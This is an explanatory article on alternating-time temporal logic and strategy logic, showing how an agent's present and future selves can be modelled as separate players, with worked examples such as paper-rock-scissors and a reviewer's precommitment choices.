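# Modelling an Agent's Future Selves as Separate Players in Alternating-Time Temporal Logic and Strategy Logic

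## What do alternating-time temporal logic and strategy logic say about agents?

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) and strategy logic are formal languages for describing what the players in a game can bring about. Computer scientists developed them to specify systems whose parts act on their own, such as processors that share memory, or a train and the controller of a crossing gate. An ATL formula might mean that the controller can keep the train out of the crossing whatever the train does. Strategy logic also has variables that stand for strategies, so a formula can compare two strategies or assign the same strategy to two players.

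A player is only an owner of some choices, so the players need not be different people or machines. Modelling an agent's future selves as separate players means dividing the agent's decisions among them. For example, someone who agrees today to review a paper and has to write the review next week can appear in the model as one player who accepts or declines and another who writes the review or doesn't. Whether the first player can make sure that the review gets written is then a question about ability in a game.

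Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced ATL in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, a 1997 conference paper that they expanded into a journal article in 2002. Older temporal logics could express that something happens on every possible course of events, or on at least one. Neither quite fits a component that controls only part of what happens. In one of their examples, a processor must never lose access to a memory cell. The older kind of formula guarantees only that all the processors together could give it access, while the ATL formula guarantees access no matter what the other processors do.

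Model checking means deciding by algorithm whether a given model satisfies a given formula. For ATL, the task is usually to find every state of the model where the formula is true.

### States, moves and strategies

Both logics describe a kind of model called a concurrent game structure. In the definition that Alur and colleagues give, it consists of:

- a finite number of players and a finite set of states;
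- a set of basic propositions, and a labelling that fixes which of them are true in each state;
- for each player in each state, at least one available move;
- a transition function, which gives the next state for every combination of moves, one move per player.

In every round, all players move at once, and play goes on forever. To represent a game that ends, the modeller makes its final states loop back to themselves. All players see the current state, an assumption that holds from here on.

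In a turn-based structure, only one player has a choice in each state, and every other player has a single available move. The train and its gate are an example with four states. Outside the gate, the train chooses whether to stay there or request entry. After a request, the controller grants it, denies it or delays. If granted permission, the train either enters or gives up the permission. Once the train is inside, the controller either keeps the gate closed or reopens it to new requests, which puts the train outside again.

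A strategy is a rule for choosing a player's moves. A memoryless strategy assigns a move to each state. A memory-based strategy assigns a move to each finite history of states, so it can assign different moves to the first and second visits to the same state. Bulling, Goranko and Jamroga (2015), in *Logics for Reasoning About Strategic Abilities in Multi-player Games*, illustrate the difference with a prison escape. Frank, a prisoner who has learned the passwords, can walk back and forth between a rear and a front exit and try the password at either. Charlie, a guard he has bribed, can keep quiet or raise the alarm. Suppose Charlie raises the alarm on Frank's first visit to each exit, keeps quiet on later visits to the rear one, and always raises the alarm at the front. Frank escapes if he starts at the rear, walks to the front, comes back and only then gives the password. No memoryless strategy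 gets him out, because it must assign the same move to both visits to the rear exit.

Once some players have fixed their strategies, the outcomes from a state are all the infinite plays that can still happen if the other players may make any legal move. There is exactly one outcome when every player's strategy is fixed, and every play from that state is an outcome when none is.

### Ability in ATL

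The grammar of ATL fits on one line:

φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ | ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U φ)

Here p is a basic proposition and A is any set of players, including the empty set. X means "in the next state", G "now and at all later times", and U "until". F, "now or at some later time", is an abbreviation: ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F φ is short for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(true U φ). The coalition modality ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means that the players in A have strategies that guarantee what follows, whatever everyone else does. The truth conditions at a state q spell this out:

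- p is true at q if the labelling makes it true there, and ¬ and ∧ work as usual.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X φ is true at q if the players in A have strategies such that, in every outcome from q, φ is true in the state after q.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G φ is true at q if they have strategies such that φ is true in every state of every outcome.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ U ψ) is true at q if they have strategies such that every outcome reaches a state where ψ is true, with φ true in all the states before it.

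The order of the quantifiers matters because A must have *some* joint strategy that works against *all* behaviour by the others. Alur and colleagues also describe this as a contest in which a protagonist moves for everyone in A, and an antagonist who has seen those moves then moves for everyone else. This standard is demanding because, as Bulling and colleagues point out, the analysis makes no assumption about whether the opponents are rational and treats them as one collective adversary. If an agent is split into selves, today's self counts as able to achieve only what it could secure against a later self determined to prevent it, even if no later self would want to.

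With the empty coalition, ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F p means that every possible play reaches p. With all the players in the coalition, the formula means that some play reaches p. A model with one player has only these two cases, so for an agent who makes all the choices, "the agent can guarantee p" and "p can happen" are equivalent. They can differ once another player makes some of the decisions.

A player who can guarantee each of two outcomes separately may not be able to guarantee both together, because they may need different moves. Bulling and colleagues give the example of a player who can guarantee being rich in the next state, and can guarantee being happy in the next state, but cannot guarantee being both.

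Formulas can also sit inside one another. In the train model, this one is true whenever the train is outside the gate:

⟨⟨train⟩⟩F (request ∧ ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩F grant ∧ ⟨⟨controller⟩⟩G ¬grant)

The train can bring about a request, and at that point the controller can make sure that a grant comes and can equally make sure that none ever does. The last two parts do not contradict each other, since each is a claim about what the controller could do and the controller will do only one of them. (On the standard reading, an inner modality also lets its players drop any strategy that an outer modality chose for them.)

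ATL requires each temporal operator to come directly after a coalition modality ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. The larger logic ATL* drops this restriction and allows any combination of temporal operators after ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. For example, ATL has no equivalent of the ATL* formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F G ¬request ∨ G F grant), which means that player a can ensure that either requests eventually stop for good or grants keep coming forever.

Because of this restriction, ATL formulas have the same truth values under memoryless and memory-based strategies, which *Positional Properties in Temporal Logic* (2026) describes as well known. For a goal like F p, in each state from which the coalition can force p, it needs only a move that brings p closer, regardless of how it reached that state. Frank needed a memory only because Charlie had settled on one particular plan that depended on the past. The ATL formula ⟨⟨Frank⟩⟩F escaped requires a strategy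 for Frank that works against every plan Charlie might have, including raising the alarm every time, so it is false with or without memory.

In ATL*, memory can matter even when there is only one agent. For example, a player might be at a crossroads where one road leads to a place where p is true and another to a place where q is true, with both leading back to the crossroads. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩(F p ∧ F q) is true if the player can remember having taken the first road, but false if the player is limited to memoryless strategies, which choose the same road every time. According to *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026), the memoryless version of ATL* requires only the coalition to use memoryless strategies, and restricting the opponents as well can change which formulas are true, because they may need memory to defeat a memoryless strategy.

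### What "cannot force" means

A game of paper, rock, scissors is enough to test most of this. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, model it with two players, Alice (a) and Bob (b), and three states. Play starts in an idle state. If one player's throw beats the other's, the game moves to a state where that player has won and stays there forever. After a tie, the game stays in the idle state for another round. Let p be the proposition "Alice has won". The following evaluations, all at the idle state, are worked out from the definitions.

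⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is false. Alice has three moves to try, and Bob has a reply to each that beats or ties it.

⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is also false, although Alice now has as many rounds as she likes. Any strategy of hers prescribes one definite throw after each history of ties, and Bob might make the same throw as her in every round. This play is an outcome of her strategy, and nobody ever wins in it.

⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩F p is true. Alice throws paper, Bob throws rock, and there is no one outside the coalition to interfere.

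So Alice cannot force a win in the next round. She cannot force *not* winning either, because whatever she throws, Bob might throw the thing it beats. The formula ¬⟨⟨a⟩⟩X p is therefore true and ⟨⟨a⟩⟩X ¬p is false. They differ in the order of their quantifiers. "Alice cannot force p" means that for each of her moves, some reply leads to ¬p. "Alice can force not-p" means that she has one move after which every reply leads to ¬p.

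The opposite of winning at some time is never winning, so the formula to compare with ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p is ⟨⟨a⟩⟩G ¬p, which is also false here, and not ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F ¬p. The formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F ¬p is true, but only because Alice has not won at the start.

A third claim, that Bob can prevent p, is easy to confuse with these two. In this game, ⟨⟨b⟩⟩X ¬p is false because, for each of Bob's throws, Alice has one that beats it. So Alice may be unable to force an outcome that Bob is also unable to prevent. In a turn-based game, by contrast, Alur and colleagues note that if a coalition cannot force a result, the remaining players can force its opposite. But even there, a player who cannot force p may also be unable to force not-p. For example, once the train has requested entry, the controller moves next, so the train can force neither a grant nor the absence of one in the next state. An earlier self is in the same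 position whenever a later self makes the decision that determines the outcome.

The verdict on Alice may seem harsh, since she would do reasonably well by throwing at random. If she picks each throw with probability one third, she is equally likely to win, lose or tie each round whatever Bob does, and she eventually wins with probability one half. Standard ATL cannot express that probability. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman (2026), in *A Look Back at Strategy Logic*, regard this as a real weakness of combining simultaneous moves with deterministic strategies, which in effect makes one player move first and lets the other respond. They note that randomising adds no power in two-player turn-based games with goals of the kind discussed here. Two selves who act at different times take turns, so the weakness affects them much less than it affects Alice and Bob.

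### Strategies with names

ATL can express that a suitable strategy exists, but it cannot refer to that strategy again. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman removed this limit for two-player turn-based games in *Strategy Logic* (conference paper 2007, journal version 2010) by introducing variables that range over strategies. In 2010, Fabio Mogavero, Aniello Murano and Moshe Vardi extended the idea to any number of players who move simultaneously, and they developed it further with Giuseppe Perelli. "Strategy logic" below means this multi-player version.

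It separates two steps that ATL performs together. The first is choosing a strategy: ∃x means "there is a strategy x" and ∀x means "for every strategy x". The second is binding a player to it: (a,x) means "player a now follows x". (Mogavero and colleagues write their quantifiers with double brackets; ∃ and ∀ avoid confusion with coalitions.) The truth conditions mirror the two steps:

- ∃x φ is true if there is some strategy for which φ is true once x stands for it, and ∀x φ if the same goes for every strategy.
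- (a,x)φ is true if φ is true once player a follows the strategy that x stands for.
- When every player is bound, their strategies determine a single play, and X, F, G and U refer to that play.

*Strategy Logic, Imperfect Information, and Hyperproperties* (2025) makes the separation explicit by using two records. A quantifier changes the record of which strategy each variable stands for, and a binding changes the record of which strategy each player follows.

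In the game between Alice and Bob, ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F p becomes

∃x ∀y (a,x)(b,y) F p

The formula ∃x ∀y (a,x)(b,y) F p means that Alice has a strategy x with which she wins at some point, whatever strategy y Bob follows. It is false because, once x is fixed, one of the possible choices for y copies it. With the quantifiers swapped, the formula ∀y ∃x (a,x)(b,y) F p is true, because for any given strategy of Bob's, Alice has one that beats its first throw. The two formulas differ only in which player's strategy is chosen with knowledge of the other's.

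Because a strategy no longer belongs to a particular player, two players can follow the same one. The formula ∃x (a,x)(b,x) F p means that there is a strategy x with which Alice eventually wins if both players use it. This is false, because two players with the same strategy always tie, but ∃x ∃y (a,x)(b,y) F p, which lets their strategies differ, is true. Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2017), in a second paper called *Reasoning About Strategies*, mention that sharing strategies is useful in the theory of board games such as Hex, where a classic argument has one player steal the other's strategy. A shared strategy could also express the requirement that several selves of one agent all act on a single policy.

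The best-known thing that strategy logic can express is a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Give Alice a goal ψ and Bob a goal χ, each of which a play either meets or fails to meet. An equilibrium exists if this sentence is true:

∃x ∃y (a,x)(b,y) [ ((∃z (a,z) ψ) → ψ) ∧ ((∃z (b,z) χ) → χ) ]

The opening part picks a strategy for each player and binds the player to it. The first half of the bracket rebinds Alice to an arbitrary strategy z while Bob keeps y, and requires that if any z would meet her goal, the original strategies already meet it. The second half does the same for Bob.

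If Alice and Bob each want to win, the sentence is false at the idle state. Under any pair of strategies, at least one of them does not win. The other player's strategy fixes a definite first throw, so the player who does not win could have won by switching to the throw that beats it. If Bob instead wants only for the game to end, the sentence is true. When Alice throws paper and Bob throws rock, both meet their goals and neither can gain by changing strategy. The sentence considers only deterministic strategies. Its goals are all or nothing, so it cannot represent a player who slightly prefers one outcome to another.

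How much of this is really beyond ATL* depends on the setting. Mogavero and colleagues give the equilibrium sentence as something that ATL* cannot express in games with many players who move simultaneously. In the original two-player turn-based setting, Chatterjee and colleagues showed that ATL* can express the existence of an equilibrium after all, by way of a translation that can make formulas very much longer. They also found a shorter formula that ATL* cannot express even there. In the notation used here, with r and s as any two propositions, it is

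∃x (a,x) [ (∃y (b,y) G r) ∧ (∃z (b,z) G s) ]

Strategy logic can express that player a has a single strategy under which b can choose either to keep r true forever or to keep s true forever. The formula ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩G r ∧ ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩G s is too weak, because a may use a different strategy for each half. The formula ⟨⟨a,b⟩⟩G(r ∧ s) is too strong, because r and s must both stay true on the same play. If a is an earlier self and b a later one, the strategy logic formula means that the earlier self can adopt a plan now that leaves the later self to choose between r and s.

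## How is one agent turned into several players?

Economists were treating one person as several long before either logic existed. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who has a fixed stock to consume and draws up a plan for using it over the coming years. If the person is free to reconsider later, and nothing unexpected happens in the meantime, will the plan survive? In general it won't. At date τ the person ranks plans by

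∫ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt

where C(t) is consumption at time t, u is the satisfaction it gives at that time, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away t is from the present date τ. As τ moves forward the weights shift, and the plan that looked best last year may no longer be the best use of what is left. The person is sure to confirm earlier plans only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, which means discounting all future dates at one constant rate. Many people don't. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, mention the common preference for $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, which reverses once the 30 days have passed and the choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow.

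Strotz described a person over time as "an infinity of individuals" and compared the situation to a family of brothers. The oldest brother decides how to share out each year's income from an estate. Every year the oldest dies and the next one takes over, with his own view of who should get what, so each brother controls the division only for the year he is in charge.

Game theorists arrived at a similar split while working on a different problem. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) wanted to rule out equilibria that depend on unreasonable behaviour in parts of a game that nobody expects to reach. The usual table of a game, in which each player picks one complete plan at the start, does not show this behaviour. Selten therefore introduced the agent normal form, which assigns a separate player to each information set, a group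 of decision points that the original player cannot tell apart. Each new player only chooses the move at that information set. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) traces the underlying idea to Harold Kuhn's 1953 work.

Strotz's selves disagree because each has its own weights. *Efficient evolutionary dynamics with extensive-form games* (2013) describes the selves in the agent normal form as fictitious copies of one agent, all with the same utility. ATL needs neither assumption, because a concurrent game structure contains no preferences. Splitting an agent in ATL therefore divides only its control over what happens.

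A literature search turned up no paper devoted to this encoding in ATL. The construction here combines standard definitions, and the results about it are derived from those definitions, not taken from published theorems.

### Dividing the decisions

The starting point is a concurrent game structure in which the whole agent is a single player a, possibly alongside other players. The split has four steps:

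1. List a's decision points, meaning the states in which a has at least two moves.
2. Divide the decision points into groups, called cells, with each decision point in exactly one cell.
3. Replace a with one self for each cell. In its own cell, a self has all the moves that a had there. In every other state its only move is to wait.
4. Work out the next state with the old transition function, using the move of the self who owns the current state where the function asks for a's move.

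In a state where agent a had only one move, every self waits and the transition function uses that move. The states, their labels and the other players do not change.

Giving inactive players a "wait" action is a standard device. In the textbook chapters *Sequential Games*, it is every inactive player's only feasible action, which removes the need to keep track of who is active. *Strategies in Sabotage Games* (2026) adds a skip action to a structure for ATL* so that one player can let the other move. In the split structure, waiting ensures that only the owner's move counts.

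If agent a was the only player, the resulting game is turn-based. If there are other players, they can still move at the same time as whichever self of a is acting. Economists and mathematicians also study games that combine several agents with their future selves. In the games of *Variance strikes back* (2025), each agent plays against both the other agents and its own future selves. In a solution, no agent gains by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs, and no later self of any agent wants to depart from that agent's plan.

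### The review example

We can now model the reviewer from the introduction exactly. Player *now* is the self who answers the journal's editor today, and player *later* is the self who has the free hours next week. If the reviewer declines, someone else writes a mediocre review. The model has three variants, each adding one move for *now*.

| State | Owner | Moves and results | Variants |
|---|---|---|---|
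| Offer | now | accept → accepted; decline → mediocre review | 1, 2, 3 |
| Offer | now | accept with a deposit → deposit paid | 2, 3 |
| Offer | now | accept with a lock → locked | 3 |
| Accepted | later | write → good review; idle → no review | 1, 2, 3 |
| Deposit paid | later | write → good review; idle → no review, deposit lost | 2, 3 |
| Locked | later | write → good review | 3 |

Every final state loops back to itself. The propositions *good*, *mediocre* and *none* record which kind of review the editor gets, and *forfeit* is true only where *later* has idled after *now* paid a deposit. A reviewer who writes after paying the deposit gets it back, so this play ends in the same state as writing without a deposit. Variant 1 has three possible plays, variant 2 five and variant 3 six.

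Strotz described two ways to precommit. A person can arrange a penalty for their future self, as with the deposit, or bind that self irrevocably, as with the lock. The deposit leaves *later* with both moves and changes only the result of idling, while the lock leaves *later* with a single move, so the locked state is no longer a decision point.

### Which decisions belong together

The construction works for any cells, so the modeller has to decide what a self is.

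The most common choice is one self per time step. He and Zhou (2021), in their survey *Who Are I*, use it for an agent who decides at dates 0, 1, …, T − 1. Each date's self picks that date's action, taking as given what the later selves will do. In all three variants of the review example, this gives the selves *now* and *later*. In models where the same state can occur at different times, the modeller has to add a clock to the states before dividing them among the selves. Otherwise, being at a crossroads on Monday and being there on Tuesday would be one decision point, belonging to one self.

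Selten's choice, one self per information set, usually gives more selves than dividing by time. In Kuhn poker, a card game that Farina (2024) uses as an example in *Foundations of extensive-form games*, two players each receive one card from a deck containing a jack, a queen and a king. The first player either checks or bets. If the first player checks and the second bets, the first must then fold or call. The first player therefore makes at most two decisions in a game, so dividing by time gives two selves. But this player has six information sets, one for each card at each decision, so the agent normal form gives six selves. One of them only decides whether to call with a queen after checking and facing a bet. The second player also has six selves, which makes twelve players in all.

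When players always know the current state, each information set contains just one decision point. In variant 2 of the review example, *later* would then become two players, one who acts after a plain acceptance and one who acts after a deposit, and no play reaches both.

*Decision making in stochastic extensive form II* (2024) associates the multiple-selves approach with the principle that an agent should act only once. These ways of dividing an agent normally respect that principle, but dividing by version does not. A version might be a program before or after an update, or a committee before or after an election. Its cell contains every decision made while it is in charge, so the states must record which version is in charge. Versions need not follow one another in a fixed order. A person's sober and drunk selves, for example, can alternate for years. The handover can itself be a move.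 If the old program decides whether to install the update, it also decides whether the new program will ever make a decision.

(A cell boundary can also run through an information set. Two selves then own situations that the original agent could not tell apart, and the modeller has to specify what each of them knows.)

### When the future has no end

Dividing an agent by time becomes a problem when the agent never stops making decisions. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, a consumer chooses between pizza and pasta every evening, prefers pizza, and dislikes eating the same thing twice in a row. The structure needs only three states: the start, having last eaten pizza, and having last eaten pasta. But there is no last evening, so one self per evening means infinitely many selves.

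The standard definition of a concurrent game structure allows only finitely many players. *Complexity and Expressivity of Branching- and Alternating-Time Temporal Logics* (2018) likewise defines ATL formulas over a finite set of agent names. A clock that never stops would also make the number of states infinite. The truth conditions for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ would still make sense in such a model, but an algorithm that takes the whole structure as input could never finish reading it.

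One substitute is a finite horizon. With a horizon of seven evenings, there are seven selves and a clock that counts to seven, after which the structure loops in a final state. Lattimore and Hutter, whose agent may be immortal and has one player for each time step, also use finite, truncated games. The drawback is that the model leaves out everything after the horizon. A goal that the consumer could first reach on the eighth evening counts as unreachable for everyone, and G p requires p to hold only for the seven evenings and in whatever final state the modeller has chosen.

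Another option is to use one player per state, which always gives a finite number of players. One self then chooses dinner after every pizza evening, another chooses after every pasta evening, and a third chooses on the first evening. The future can still be endless, and the model needs no clock. However, the selves no longer belong to particular times. The pizza self on Tuesday is the same player as the pizza self ten years later, and a strategy for it covers all those evenings.

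The coarsest substitute has only two players, *now* for the first evening and *later* for all the others. It works directly here because the start state never recurs. In models where the start state does recur, the states need a marker to distinguish the first visit from later ones.

Combining all the later selves into one player, *later*, loses nothing when the question is what *now* can force on its own, even though those selves could disagree with each other. The truth conditions of ATL already allow everyone outside the coalition to make any legal move, so a given strategy for *now* has the same outcomes whether the remaining decisions belong to one player or to a thousand. Dividing *later* into finer cells matters only for questions about particular groups of selves, such as whether this evening's and tomorrow evening's selves could together ensure a week without repeats.

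### What the selves can do together

If all the selves of a split agent cooperate, they should be able to force exactly what the whole agent could. With perfect information they can, and the proof consists of turning a strategy for the whole agent into strategies for the selves and back again.

Suppose the selves s₁, …, sₖ have strategies f₁, …, fₖ. To glue them into a single strategy f for the whole agent, look at the last state of the history h so far and follow the self who owns it:

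f(h) = fᵢ(h), where sᵢ owns the last state of h.

If no self owns that state, the whole agent has only one move there and f prescribes it.

Now suppose instead that the whole agent has a strategy f. To cut it into pieces, give each self the part that covers its own cell:

fᵢ(h) = f(h) if sᵢ owns the last state of h, and fᵢ(h) = wait otherwise.

In both directions, the move that takes effect after any history is the same in the split structure as in the original. The other players also have the same moves available, so the same next states can follow. By induction from the starting state, the two structures have the same outcomes. Whether a strategy guarantees X p, F p, G p or any other goal depends only on its outcomes, so the coalition of selves can force a goal if and only if the whole agent can.

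In variant 1 of the review example, *now* might accept and *later* might write. Combining these strategies gives the reviewer's ordinary plan to accept the paper and then review it, and splitting that plan gives the two strategies again.

The argument still works if other players join the coalition, because their strategies carry over unchanged. It also works if the whole agent is outside the coalition, because its possible moves are the same before and after the split. So in any formula of ATL or ATL*, replacing agent a with the full set of selves inside every coalition modality leaves the truth value the same in every state. This holds whether or not strategies may use memory, because gluing memoryless strategies together gives a memoryless strategy, and cutting up a memoryless strategy gives memoryless strategies.

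In strategy logic, "the whole agent has a strategy" becomes "there are strategies x₁ and x₂, one for each self", and the two quantifiers must stay next to each other. In ∃x₁ ∀y ∃x₂, where y is an opponent's strategy, the second self's strategy may depend on the opponent's entire plan, including what the opponent would do in the future, an advantage the original agent did not have.

The cutting step relies on perfect information, because the piece fᵢ may depend on everything in the history h, including what happened while other selves were acting. A self who had forgotten or never seen part of h might be unable to follow its piece.

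The proof shows that a suitable joint strategy exists, but not that separate selves would settle on it, even if they all want the same result. For example, suppose a person can stop now and receive 1, or continue and then choose between 2 and 0. The best plan is to continue and take 2. Now give the two decisions to two selves who both care about the person's total, and suppose the first stops and the second plans to choose 0 if the first continues. The first self can't do better by continuing, since that leads to 0. The second can't do better by changing its plan, because its decision never comes up and the total is 1 either way. This is a Nash equilibrium between the selves, although the undivided person would do better by changing both moves at once.

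Etessami (2014), in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, points out that a game with perfect recall, in which players remember their own earlier moves, has exactly the same perfect equilibria as its agent normal form but need not have the same Nash equilibria. Selten's perfect equilibria are a stricter kind that must remain reasonable when every player might occasionally make a mistake. The bad equilibrium in the example fails this test. If the first self might continue by accident, the second has a reason to plan for 2, which then gives the first a reason to continue.

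### Larger and smaller selves

The choice of cells affects which ATL formulas are true, but with perfect information, merging cells never reduces what *now* can force.

If the merged cells all belong to other selves, nothing changes for *now*, for the same reason that the two-player substitute was harmless. Otherwise, *now* takes over another self's cell. Any strategy that *now* had before the merger can be extended by fixing an arbitrary legal move after each history that ends in the new cell. Every outcome of the extended strategy was already an outcome of the old one, since the cell's former owner might have made the same moves. So any goal that was true in all the old outcomes is true in all the new ones.

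The merger can add abilities, because *now* may choose the new moves well instead of arbitrarily. If *now* takes over every cell, it becomes the whole agent. In the review example, when *now* absorbs *later*, one player again controls whether the review gets written.

*Now* may therefore gain abilities as its cell grows, so a formula such as ¬⟨⟨now⟩⟩F p can be true under a fine division and false under a coarser one. More complicated formulas that contain negations can change in either direction. A claim that a present self cannot secure something should therefore specify how much the present includes. For example, a reviewer's *now* includes the decision to write if it lasts until the deadline, but not if it ends with the reply to the editor.

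At the opposite extreme, a self can control too little time to affect the course of events. He and Zhou discuss this problem in continuous-time models, where changing the action at a single instant leaves the path of the system unchanged. The definition of equilibrium they review therefore gives each self a short interval and examines what happens as its length shrinks towards zero. Concurrent game structures avoid the problem by using discrete steps, in which one move can be enough to determine the next state, but the modeller still has to decide how much time a step represents.

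## What can the present self force its later selves to do?

"The reviewer can get a good review written" could mean that *now* can guarantee a good review alone, that *now* can guarantee one only together with *later*, or that *now* can put *later* in a position to guarantee one. ATL has a different formula for each. The table also includes the weaker goal of getting the editor a review of any quality. All the verdicts are for the offer state and follow directly from the truth conditions of ATL.

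| Formula | Variant 1 (no commitment) | Variant 2 (adds the deposit) | Variant 3 (adds the lock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⟨⟨now⟩⟩F good | false | false | true, by locking |
| ⟨⟨now,later⟩⟩F good | true | true | true |
| ⟨⟨now⟩⟩X⟨⟨later⟩⟩F good | true, by accepting | true, by accepting | true, by accepting |
| ⟨⟨now⟩⟩F (good ∨ mediocre) | true, by declining | true, by declining | true, by declining or locking |

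*Now* can guarantee a good review on its own only in variant 3, by using the lock. In variants 1 and 2, declining leads to a mediocre review, and both ways of accepting leave *later* free to idle. Because the game is turn-based, *now*'s inability to force a good review means that *later* can prevent one. The formula ⟨⟨later⟩⟩G ¬good is therefore true at the offer in both variants, and *later*'s strategy is to idle whenever it can.

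The two selves can always get a good review together, just as the undivided reviewer could.

The formula ⟨⟨now⟩⟩X⟨⟨later⟩⟩F good is true because *now* can accept, and after a plain acceptance *later* can guarantee that a good review appears. *Later* can also guarantee that none does, like the gate controller after the train's request. With more selves, the ability may have to pass through several of them. If a third self, *last*, had to send the finished review to the editor, *later* could not guarantee on its own that the editor gets it, and the formula would become ⟨⟨now⟩⟩X⟨⟨later⟩⟩X⟨⟨last⟩⟩F good.

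*Now* can also guarantee that the editor gets some review, because declining produces one that doesn't depend on *later*. But in variants 1 and 2, *now* has to choose between this guarantee and the chance of a good review. Declining gives up the good review, and accepting risks getting none at all. The following formula asks for both after the same move:

⟨⟨now⟩⟩X (⟨⟨later⟩⟩F good ∧ ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F (good ∨ mediocre))

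It is true only in variant 3, where *now* can use the lock.

### Working backwards from the goal

A general method gives the same verdicts and shows where they come from. To find the states where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p is true, Alur and colleagues start with the states where p is already true. They then repeatedly add every state from which the players in A can make sure that the next state is in the set so far. The computation stops when a round adds nothing. In a turn-based game, the test for adding a state depends on who owns it:

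- If a player in A owns the state, at least one move must lead into the set.
- If anyone else owns the state, every move must lead into the set.

Here is the computation of ⟨⟨now⟩⟩F good in variants 1 and 3.

| Round | Added in variant 1 | Added in variant 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | good review | good review |
| 1 | nothing, so the computation stops | locked |
| 2 | | offer |
| 3 | | nothing, so the computation stops |

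In variant 1, *later* chooses the move at the accepted state, so that state joins the set only if both moves lead into the set. Writing does, but idling leads to the state with no review, so the accepted state stays out. *Now* chooses the move at the offer, which needs only one move that leads into the set. Accepting leads to the accepted state and declining leads to the mediocre review, and neither is in the set. The final states with a mediocre review or no review never join, because they lead only back to themselves.

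In variant 3, the locked state joins the set in round 1 because its only move leads to a good review. The offer joins in round 2 because one of *now*'s four moves leads to the locked state. The accepted state stays out for the same reason as before, and so does the state where *now* has paid a deposit.

The computation also gives *now* a strategy, which is to move from each of its own states in the set to a state that entered in an earlier round. The round in which a state entered is the largest number of moves that *now* might need to reach the goal from there.

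Putting both selves in the coalition changes the verdict on variant 1, though the model is the same. The only difference in the test is that the accepted state, where *Later* moves, now needs at least one move that leads into the set, whereas before every move had to. The accepted state therefore enters the set in round 1, and the offer enters in round 2.

For a goal with G, the computation instead starts with all the states where the goal's condition is true and repeatedly removes those from which the coalition can't guarantee staying in the set. For ⟨⟨now⟩⟩G ¬none in variant 1, the starting set contains every state except the one with no review. The first round removes the accepted state, since *later* might idle there. The offer state stays because *now* can decline, and the second round removes nothing.

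### What counts as force

In all three variants, *now* moves only once, so ⟨⟨now⟩⟩F good is true at the offer exactly when ⟨⟨now⟩⟩X⟨⟨∅⟩⟩F good is true. The present self can therefore force a result, such as a good review, only by reaching a state from which that result follows whatever the later selves do.

*Now* can do this by removing the bad move, as the lock does, or by keeping the bad move and making it harmless. If *now* could arrange for a colleague to write a good review whenever *later* idled, the editor would still get a good review. The formula ⟨⟨now⟩⟩F good is true in both cases, even though the two arrangements feel very different to the person living with them.

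With a deposit of any size, *Later* can still idle, and the editor then gets no review. Deposits work because of what later selves want, which the model leaves out.

ATL can still express what the deposit changes. The formula ⟨⟨now⟩⟩F (good ∨ forfeit) is false in variant 1 and true in variant 2, because *now* can pay the deposit and so ensure that either a good review arrives or the reviewer loses the money. *Later* then decides which one happens.

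More generally, taking moves away from *later* never reduces what *now* can force alone, as long as *later* keeps at least one move in each state. Every play that remains possible was possible before, so a strategy that worked against more moves still works against fewer. It follows that giving *later* extra moves never adds to what *now* can force alone. Even a useful move, such as asking the editor for an extension, adds nothing to it, because *later* might not use the move. But extra moves can make ⟨⟨now⟩⟩X⟨⟨later⟩⟩F good true where it was false, since that formula leaves the choice of moves to *later*.

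### Designing a successor

A self who uses the lock decides what next week's self will be able to do. Other present selves can choose from many more designs. For example, the current version of a program might determine which actions its next version can take.

In an ordinary concurrent game structure, *now* can't change the moves in a state, but it can go to a different state with different moves. The modeller can therefore represent the choice of a design by making one copy of the later part of the model for each design. Let L be the set of later states and D the set of designs. The construction, again derived from the standard definitions, is as follows:

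1. The copies are the pairs (q, d), with q in L and d in D.
2. When *now* chooses design d, the game moves to (q₀, d), where q₀ is the state in which the successor starts.
3. At (q, d), *later* has only the moves that design d allows in state q. There must be at least one.
4. A move that led from q to r in the original model leads from (q, d) to (r, d).

The design stays in force because no move leads from one copy to another. If a design changes where moves lead as well as which moves are available, each copy also needs its own transitions.

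Variant 3 of the review example already has this form. Its later part is a single decision, which appears in three copies as the accepted, deposit-paid and locked states. The copies can share any final state that doesn't depend on the design, as they do with the good review. Variant 3 therefore has only eight states, compared with five in variant 1.

Without sharing, there are |D| × |L| later states, which is manageable for three designs. But if a design can include or exclude each of k moves independently, there can be up to 2ᵏ designs, so twenty such moves can mean over a million copies of every later state.

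*Strategies in Sabotage Games* uses the same kind of encoding for a game in which one player deletes edges from a graph while another moves along them. Each state consists of the remaining edges and the moving player's position. By the paper's definitions, a graph with |V| points and |E| edges has 2^|E| × |V| states. The turn-based version has twice as many because each state also includes whose turn it is. In that version, even a graph with three points and three edges has 48 states.

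A modeller who only wants to compare a few designs can avoid making copies. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) extends ATL with operators that edit the model before the rest of the formula is evaluated. An edit can redirect a transition, add a state, or change whether a proposition is true in a named state. In one example, two agents each have the same two actions and leave a state only if they both choose the same one. If the modeller redirects one of the two exits back to that state, the first agent can keep the system there alone, which it could not do before.

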